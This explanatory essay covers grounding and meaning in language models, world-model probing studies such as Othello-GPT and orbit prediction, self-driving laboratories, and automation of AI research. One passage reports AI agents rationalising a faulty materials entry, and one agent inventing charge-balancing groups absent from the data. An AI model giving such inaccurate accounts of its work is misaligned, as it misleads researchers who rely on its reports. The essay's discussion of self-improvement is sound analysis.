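Many philosophers and linguists have argued that a system trained only on text can't know what any of it means. If they are right, its skills might be less general than they appear.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back answers that a native speaker would find natural. The person still doesn't understand a word, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

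A common reply is that the person is only one part of a larger system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that the memorised rules might amount to a second system within the same head.

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, published in 1990, is about meaning rather than understanding. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain it with Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, never to the things the words are about. Harnad thought a machine could avoid this problem by linking some of its symbols to its senses. Without such a link, he argued, its symbols have only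 the meaning people give them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argued that it might manage small talk but would fail when the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult.

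That prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind. They therefore considered a stronger octopus whose replies are so good that the islanders never notice the change. This version keeps the objection about meaning without claiming that the octopus would perform badly.

### How a text-trained model might refer to the world

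Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that text is less detached from the world than the dictionary suggests. People write "red" and "orange" in similar contexts partly because the colours look similar, so the patterns in how people use colour words reflect some of the structure of colour. They describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. The researchers gave it a few colour names with the red, green and blue values that computer screens use for them, and GPT-3 then did well at giving the values for other colours.

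A matching structure isn't enough for reference, however. If a model has three internal states in a fixed order, they could correspond to three people in order of height, three cities in order of size or countless other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that something has to connect the states to one of these rather than the others.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them are links from a word to sensory images, to other words, to facts in a database or to the shared assumptions of a conversation. None of these explains how the images, words, facts or assumptions come to be about anything. The paper argues that the problem therefore depends on the fifth kind, reference, which connects a representation directly to what it represents.

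In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for reference:

- The internal state carries information about something in the world, even if it does so through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training selected that state because it carries this information.

The second condition makes mistakes possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke has no function. Cells in the visual system that evolved to detect edges do make an error when they respond and no edge is there.

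Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text had seen, measured or heard about the things they described. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. However, a person who learns about uranium from a book has already connected many other words to direct experience, while a text-only model depends on other people's reports for everything.

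For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to training that comes after next-word prediction. Developers often have people rate a model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness, then reward the model for answers that would get high ratings. This training preserves the internal states that help the model give true answers. The success of those states depends on how the world is, not only on which words usually follow which.

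The weak point in this argument is the raters. If they share a false belief, training will reward answers that agree with it, so the selected states may match what the raters accept rather than what is true. The problem is smaller when a program or measurement checks the answer.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved. Readers of the blog post raised a more basic objection. One pointed out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune so that its internal states guide successful behaviour.

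Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the thermometer example, since they don't claim that reference amounts to understanding. The controller is a harder case because it seems to meet both of their conditions. They could allow that its states refer to temperature or speed in a minimal way. Their theory would remain consistent, but reference would then be a modest achievement, and we would learn little about a language model's capabilities by showing that it has reference.

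Their account also implies that having cameras or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to things. Whether direct contact with the world helps a system learn faster or discover more is a separate question.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Experiments can test whether training on sequences alone gives a network a model of what produced them, though they can't settle what meaning is. Othello is convenient for such a test. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two of their own. A single move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

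*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next move in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained a smaller program, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe succeeded, which indicated that Othello-GPT was keeping track of the board. They also found that these internal board states affected the moves it predicted.

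The network's code for the board was simpler than it first seemed. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than labelling discs black or white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so the network can use the same method to find legal moves for both players. With these labels, the researchers could change how the network represented the board by adding or subtracting a fixed set of numbers, and its predictions changed accordingly.

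This is evidence against the strongest form of the dictionary argument. Othello-GPT received only sequences of symbols, yet it reconstructed something the sequences were about. Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction alone might be enough for reference in cases like this. But researchers can train on as many Othello games as they like, and the move list completely determines the board, whereas a written description of a storm leaves out nearly everything about the storm.

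Other evidence suggests that the network's picture of the board is incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on Othello, and over 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The researchers then trained some of the networks further to reproduce the full board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task.

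In a further test of how the networks generalise, Vafa and colleagues gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked its predictions for new move lists. A network that generalises by board position should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these two measures, where 1 is perfect. It tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves.

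Another result in the same paper points the other way. The researchers trained networks to answer new questions about the board, such as whether it had more black discs than white. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got this right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. The first network had therefore learned a lot it could reuse, even though its representation of the board was distorted.

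*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar representations in chess-playing networks, and representations of space and time in language models. It describes the wider debate over whether networks learn causal models or surface statistics as still open. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate position, in which training builds as much of a world model as the score requires and some of that model is useful for other tasks.

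### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion allows a stricter test because people already know how to predict it well and have a deeper explanation for it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

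They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't seen before. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on planets and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to

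m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time, so the search method didn't cause the nonsensical results.

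They also tried three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, but the prompt didn't identify these numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. Models like these can easily state Newton's law when asked, so they failed to recognise where to apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

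In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. It learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud, so it couldn't measure distances accurately enough to use a law that depends on them.

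Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given. With 100 positions, it learned the geometry of ellipses. A simple probe could read the size and shape of the orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly, but could read the force less accurately. With only two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly, but the orbit's size and shape less accurately.

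Two positions favour Newton's approach because of how motion works. Over a short time step Δt, a planet with acceleration a moves according to

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10.0 to 10.8. At constant speed, it would next reach 11.6. If it only reaches 11.5, the difference of −0.1 comes from acceleration, which depends on the force. A network that is given 100 positions can continue the curve, but one that is given only two can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the acceleration.

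Transformers can therefore represent Newtonian forces. But Liu and colleagues had to choose the restriction that led to them, and they chose it because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. The network that learned ellipses also made better predictions, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. A self-improvement loop that kept whichever network predicted orbits best would have chosen Kepler's method over Newton's.

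Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in situations unlike its training data, such as an orbit disturbed by a new force. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also looked for forces inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use forces for a new task, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

### Whether a lack of understanding would stop growth

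Whether a system understands and whether its abilities can keep growing are separate questions. Searle assumes that his Chinese room gives excellent answers, so if his argument is right, a system can perform perfectly without understanding anything. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a lack of understanding to limit performance. The same is true of the thought experiment in which islanders never notice that an octopus is writing the replies they receive.

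An intelligence explosion requires machines that get better at building machines. A faster kernel shortens a training run whether or not AlphaEvolve understood what it was doing. Understanding may matter a great deal for whether a machine has a mind, or whether people should believe what it says, but a lack of it doesn't by itself mean that the improvement has to stop.

A wrong internal model is a different kind of failure, and it can limit performance. The network that predicted orbits had learned rules that worked for its training task but failed on a closely related one. A self-improving system would keep facing unfamiliar problems, since its later designs would increasingly differ from anything in its training data. If its knowledge of learning algorithms resembled a collection of patterns from published papers, its proposals might get worse as they departed from those papers.

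A system that makes poor proposals may still improve if it can test them, but it needs more tests, and the delay depends on how long each one takes. Suppose one system makes one good proposal in every 10 and another makes one in every 1,000. If a test takes a second, the first system finds an improvement in about 10 seconds and the second in about 17 minutes, so both could advance quickly. If each test is a week-long experiment and each system runs one test at a time, the first needs about 10 weeks and the second about 19 years.

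## What the physical world supplies, and how fast

How long an experiment takes matters only to a system that needs experiments. Some researchers have argued that every intelligent system needs them, because intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts. A narrower claim is that a system has to learn from the results of its own actions, whether or not it has a body.

### The case for a body

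The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, blamed the slow progress of AI on programs that reasoned with symbols cut off from the physical world. As an alternative, he proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system has to get its knowledge through sensors and express its goals through physical action. This was an engineer's answer to the symbol grounding problem. Brooks thought that a robot with good sensors would need little internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". If someone moves a chair, a stored map goes out of date, but a robot that looks again will see where the chair is.

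Brooks tested the idea on small robots at MIT. One, Allen, had three layers of control. In the lowest layer, each sonar echo acted as a push away from an obstacle, stronger at close range, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined push. The second layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and the third steered towards distant places. Two other robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars that followed moving objects, and their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Simple behaviour evidently needs very little computation. But people designed each layer, so a robot gained a new skill only when someone added a layer.

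Brooks also appealed to evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and expert reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start with them, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

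Language models have weakened this argument. They learned to write programs and prove theorems without first learning to move, so engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. Brooks may still be right that movement is the harder problem. The models also learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have gained some of the benefits of a body indirectly.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued more recently against learning only from text. He estimates that a child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years as a large language model gets from its training text. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Zenil and colleagues list JEPA among approaches to general intelligence based on planning and abstraction.

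The comparison of data volumes is weaker than it looks, since most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier. LeCun's point about content is stronger, because people seldom write down what their readers already know, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. A system that lacks such knowledge will struggle to control a robot, but it won't necessarily struggle to improve a learning algorithm.

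### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose systems that learn mainly from the results of their own actions (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). Such a system might run code, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. It would keep learning for months or years, and it could discover ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought.

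The proposal depends on where the rewards come from. An expert who reads a cake recipe can guess whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it was. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of signal a grounded reward. A system that learns from the expert's guesses can't learn that a recipe is excellent if it looks wrong to the expert, because the expert will mark it down.

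Silver and Sutton also imagine training a system to copy human reasoning from different periods. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments and revise their ideas to get from one way of thinking to the next. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system without this contact with the physical world would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

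In a talk described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of an infant examining toys as an example of gaining new knowledge through experience, which language models still couldn't match. The contrast is less sharp for models that train by running code, as Absolute Zero did. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as an early success of learning from experience. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Experience in their sense therefore includes interaction with software as well as with the physical world, and the two differ greatly in speed.

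They also cite an argument that a single reward could give a task-specific system broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complex environment may take many different skills. A system rewarded only for a company's profits, for example, might have to learn accounting, negotiation and engineering. Training on next-word prediction had this effect, but training on Go didn't, because the board offers nothing else to learn. A physical environment offers plenty to learn, but a system will learn only what its actions and sensors can reach, so a robot that can only mix powders won't learn to negotiate.

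### What a measurement adds

We can work out what the existing evidence implies by thinking, but not which of two explanations is right when both fit that evidence equally well. Zenil and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can fit all the observed data and still imply different outcomes under an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system.

Suppose a laboratory has tested 1,000 mixtures for making a protein. Half of them contained ingredients A and B and yielded 0.25 grams per litre. The other half contained neither and yielded 0.13. The higher yield could be due to A or to B. Both explanations fit all 1,000 results, so no amount of computation on the data could show which is right.

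Testing a mixture with A but not B would show which one is responsible. The mixture should yield 0.25 grams if A is responsible and 0.13 grams if B is. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and the measurement is accurate, this result provides one bit of information about the cause, while the first 1,000 results provided none. Knowledge of chemistry might have favoured A from the start, but that knowledge came from earlier experiments.

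*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes what can go wrong without a new measurement. AI agents searched a database of candidate materials by calculation, and a faulty entry ranked first. At least ten agents noticed its odd features, which included exposed copper atoms, low density and a lot of empty space, but they treated each one as an explanation for its exceptional performance. One agent correctly calculated a charge of +8 across the copper centres, which should have led it to reject the structure. Instead, it balanced the charge with negative groups that weren't in the file. Repeating the calculation couldn't correct the error, because the error was in the database that all the agents used.

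### The A-Lab

Measurements also need interpretation, as the dispute over the A-Lab shows. The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments based on earlier results and automated equipment carries them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the software holds a model of current knowledge, the equipment runs an experiment, and the software updates the model with the result.

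The A-Lab's software picked compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable and used the scientific literature to find ways to make them. Robots prepared the samples, and the software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which crystals produce when they scatter X-rays. The developers announced the results in 2023, and *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) gives the original claim as 41 new materials in 17 days.

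Chemists soon questioned whether the materials were new. The predictions were for ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions at random. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. They also doubted that software could reliably interpret the diffraction patterns by itself.

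In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later acknowledged that others had raised concerns about the identification and novelty of the compounds. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the correction upholds 36 of 40 reported successes and marks the other four as inconclusive. It also limits the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. That is a much weaker claim, because chemists may already know of a compound that is missing from a database.

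The correction supports the claim that the robots usually made the intended compounds, although it comes from the A-Lab's own team. The dispute matters for self-improvement because a loop learns from the results its software records. If the software mistakes a known disordered compound for a new ordered one, it will count a failed prediction as a success. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming results with a second, independent kind of measurement.

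By the corrected figures, the A-Lab made 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, which is a little over three targets attempted a day. *From prediction to realization* reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, of which researchers had made only several hundred. At the A-Lab's rate, one laboratory would need about 800 years to try a million candidates, and a thousand laboratories about ten months. Many candidates may not be worth trying. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a critique that found little evidence that the crystals predicted by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, were at once new, credible and useful.

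### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the company describes connecting its GPT-5 language model to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture that contains the contents of broken-open cells. The test protein glows green, so instruments can estimate the yield from its brightness. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, give the details of each round:

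1. GPT-5 designs plates with 384 small wells. Each plate holds four copies of 78 different mixtures, along with reference samples.
2. Software rejects any design that the laboratory can't carry out.
3. Robots dispense the ingredients, usually leave the reactions to run for 20 hours, and measure the yield.
4. GPT-5 analyses the results and designs the next round.

After six rounds in six months, a gram of the protein cost $422, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture. The account of the six rounds gives 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, but the paper's discussion gives 36,000 on more than 580.

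The lowest cost fell in every round, but the researchers were changing other things as well. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA template and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous best mixture. Performance then jumped, but because these changes came together, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed, as with ingredients A and B. GPT-5's new tools also came from the researchers rather than from the loop.

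People also made the measurements more reliable by diluting some ingredients and replacing others, which made dispensing more accurate. In the first round, the yields of identical mixtures on a plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. The changes brought the typical variation down to 17%. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so four copies of a mixture at 17% variation are about as informative as 22 copies at 40%.

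In the first three rounds, another language model acted as lead scientist and scored the designs in advance. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and Smith and colleagues couldn't establish whether the scoring helped. This limited evidence suggests that the model's scores were a poor substitute for running the reaction.

A real experiment can still mislead if its conditions differ from those that matter. The researchers retested the most promising mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes and took their cost figures from those tests. The figures for the previous best mixture come from its original publication.

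| Mixture | Cost per gram | Yield in tubes | Yield in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | $698 | 2.39 g/L | about 0.25 g/L |
| Lowest cost | $422 | 3.04 g/L | 0.29 g/L |
| Best balance across containers | $430 | 3.04 g/L | 0.72 g/L |
| Highest yield in plates | $466 | 2.77 g/L | 0.78 g/L |

The lowest-cost mixture yielded ten times as much protein in a tube as on a plate, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen. It had the lowest plate yield of the six finalists, so a loop that ranked them by plate yield alone would have put it last. The results may not carry over well to other proteins either. When the researchers tried one of the finalists on 12 other proteins, it made six of them in amounts that a standard gel test could detect.

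### Robots and simulators

Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols for this laboratory. Robotic arms carry standard-size plates between instruments, and people still prepare and load the chemicals. The robots don't learn how to move, and the setup avoids much of what makes robotics difficult, such as handling unfamiliar objects in untidy places, so its success is weak evidence of how well robots can learn.

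A robot that learns by trial and error may need far more attempts than a real machine can make in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore often train robots in simulation, where many copies can practise at once and falls cause no damage. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The simulator randomly varied properties such as the cube's size and friction, so that the real cube would fall within the range of variation seen in training.

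The gap between simulation and reality remains an obstacle. Suppose a gripper in a simulator can hold any glass with a force of 5 newtons, but a real wet glass needs 8. A program trained to use the smallest force that works will settle just above 5 and drop wet glasses, and more training in the same simulator won't help. Varying the required force between 4 and 10 newtons during training would fix the problem, but the designers would first have to realise that grip can vary that much.

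Simulated tasks also differ from real problems in their goals. Silver and Sutton observe that simulated tasks have a single, precisely defined reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many loosely defined ones. They think this is why the methods that mastered board games and video games didn't carry over to the real world. Their own proposal still relies partly on simulation. One of their examples of a grounded reward is the strength of a new material as measured in a materials simulator, which is only reliable if the simulator is accurate.

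Mistakes also do more harm in the real world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. A learning system therefore can't explore as freely in a laboratory as AlphaZero could on a simulated board.

### How much faster thinking helps

Brooks called the world its own best model, but the world can't run faster than real time. Suppose an experiment takes a week and its analysis takes a day. If a machine does the analysis instantly, the cycle falls from eight days to seven, and the laboratory completes 52 cycles a year instead of about 46, an increase of about 14%. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the experiment still takes a week and limits the overall speedup. If the analysis had also taken a week, the same machine would have doubled the pace.

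Silver and Sutton suggest that physical experience may provide a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Their example is a new drug, which needs real trials even if AI helps to design it.

Physical experiments slow progress less in some fields than in others. The last three rounds of the protein study took two months, or about 20 days each, but a reaction usually needed only 20 hours, about 4% of a round. The rest of the time presumably went on preparing materials, waiting for instruments, analysing data and improving the process. More equipment or better software could shorten much of that work. If only the reaction time remained, the rounds could be about 24 times as fast.

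A laboratory can also run experiments in parallel. If only one idea in 1,000 is good and each test takes a week, a laboratory that tests 1,000 ideas at once has a 63% chance of finding a good one in the first week. But running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. Ten such experiments take at least ten weeks, however many laboratories there are.

Choosing better experiments can save even more time. Suppose one of 1,024 ingredients ruins a reaction, and each test takes a week. Testing the ingredients one by one would take almost ten years on average. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, would take ten weeks.

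Testing the ingredients in groups can reduce this to a week. The laboratory gives each ingredient a ten-digit binary number and runs ten tests at once, one for each digit. Each test includes only the ingredients with a 1 in that position. The bad ingredient's number has a 1 wherever the reaction spoils and a 0 wherever it doesn't. This works only if there is exactly one bad ingredient, the tests are reliable and the ingredients don't affect each other, which is seldom true in biology. Still, a system much better at designing experiments might learn far more from each week than people do.

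The third way to save time is to screen candidates in simulation before testing them physically. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a simulator passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it passes 90 good ones and 999 bad ones. The laboratory then needs about 12 physical tests for each success instead of 1,000. But a candidate can also score high because of an error in the simulator, as happened with the faulty copper material. The harder a system searches for the highest simulated score, the more likely it is to find such errors, so the system still needs some physical tests.

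### Which loops need the physical world

Many self-improvement loops can check their results without physical experiments, for example by applying the rules of Go, running a proof checker or timing a program. OpenAI similarly contrasts mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas on a computer, with biology, where progress depends on experiments that take time and money.

Much AI research can be done entirely in software. A researcher can test a new learning rule by training a network with it and measuring the network's score. Large tests may take weeks and need scarce compute, but researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. A loop confined to software could therefore complete many cycles in the time a laboratory takes to complete one.

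Physical delays return when the next improvement requires something that a computer can't test. Engineers can simulate much of a new chip, but a factory still has to make it before anyone can use it. A robot's hand eventually has to pick up real objects. A medical trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the outcome. They need past trials to show that the sign is reliable. Rapid progress in software might therefore help medicine a lot by improving the choice of experiments, but the length of the trials would then limit the pace again.

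## When the single task is AI research

AI research differs from tasks such as Go or sorting because it produces better learning systems. Walsh distinguishes skill at a task from skill at improving the learning system, but for a program whose task is AI research, these are the same skill. If narrow programs could do this work, runaway growth might not require general intelligence.

### Drexler's argument

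The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many narrow tools, none of them a general agent, could automate AI research between them and so drive an intelligence explosion. Earlier accounts had usually pictured a single machine that redesigns itself. Drexler started from the way people already produce AI systems, through research and development. His argument goes roughly as follows:

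1. AI research consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them one at a time.
2. Each automated task makes it faster to build new AI tools, including tools for the tasks that people still do.
3. People's share of the work shrinks, so AI technology comes closer and closer to improving itself. Drexler calls this "asymptotically recursive" improvement.
4. At no point does any one program need general ability, or the power to change itself.

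Suppose one program speeds up training code, another searches for better network designs, a third writes practice problems, and a fourth looks for errors in test results. None could do another's job. But with faster training code, testing network designs takes less computing time, and a better design improves the next version of all four programs. In Chalmers's terms, the self-amplifying capacity G would belong to the collection and not to any program in it.

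Drexler calls such tools services, and they include "the service of developing new services". General intelligence would then mean that the collection of services can produce a program for almost any new task. He also separates learning from competence. A program that designs translation systems has to be good at designing them but doesn't have to be able to translate.

Drexler expected self-modifying agents to appear, if at all, in a world that already had superintelligent services. In his account, any technique that let an agent improve itself would also help developers improve their other systems, so they would probably use it in ordinary research first.

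### Whether research needs general ability

The opposing view is that nobody can divide research into narrow tasks without losing something essential. Someone has to choose among thousands of possible experiments, notice when an odd result matters, and see that a method from one field solves a problem in another. If tools can't do these things, people will limit how fast research goes. By Amdahl's law, if tools did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 10%, research would be only ten times as fast.

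In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in June 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that general intelligence will require new ideas. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. In a passage quoted in noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that current systems do best, in which enormous persistence finds many easy gains.

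Patel's comparison works well for some AI research. A training run can show whether a change to a learning algorithm helps, much as Lean can show whether a proof is correct. But a result from a small model is less conclusive than a proof check, because the same change may not help a large model, and testing it on one is expensive.

So far, general language models have done much of the work that Drexler assigned to specialised tools. This supports the view that research needs breadth, although developers may just find one general tool more convenient than many narrow ones. Drexler's account of where the improvement happens has held up better, since it happens in companies where people, computers and many copies of a model work together on the next model.

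### What systems do at each step

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a new learning rule would train language models faster. She has to choose this question over others, write the code, test the new rule against the old one, and decide whether the difference is real and large enough to matter.

AI now does most of the coding. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, largely because its model Claude writes much of the code while the engineer directs and reviews. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

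Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small language model. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. The task has an excellent outside test, because a clock measures the result. But the difference is less dramatic in time saved, since a threefold speed-up removes 67% of the running time and a 52-fold one removes 98%. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, the effect on research depends on how much time the code took originally, and engineers have usually optimised a company's main training code already.

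Faster coding also changes which experiments people run. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The training run still takes time. If an idea takes two days to implement and five days to test, cutting implementation to two hours makes the whole experiment about 1.4 times as fast. The bigger gain may come from ideas that nobody would otherwise have tried, provided there is enough compute to test them.

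OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

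Systems seem much weaker at judging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from them. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

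Two cases are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers too harshly. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, the agents failed after finishing the part of the work that is easiest to check, as the evidence on self-training loops would suggest.

There is even less evidence on how well machines choose research questions. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, people supplied the questions, as they do at OpenAI. A fair test of a machine's choices would be slow, because it can take months to find out whether a question was worth asking.

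### Anthropic's measures of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. The percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they rely partly on a system judging its own work.

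The figure also measures a share of work, which may differ from a share of progress, since Claude could be leading the most routine quarter of the research. If the 26% is a share of the total time, Claude's part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from help with work that people still lead.

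Staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR, which had struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

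Even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't mean that the company's models improve 12 times as fast. If people work 12 times as fast on 55% of what it takes to build a model, and the other 45% takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 2.

Anthropic was more cautious about its overall pace. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it reported no sustained doubling. But Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The private version also said that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public wording therefore wasn't false, but it gave readers little idea of how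 close the company was to the threshold.

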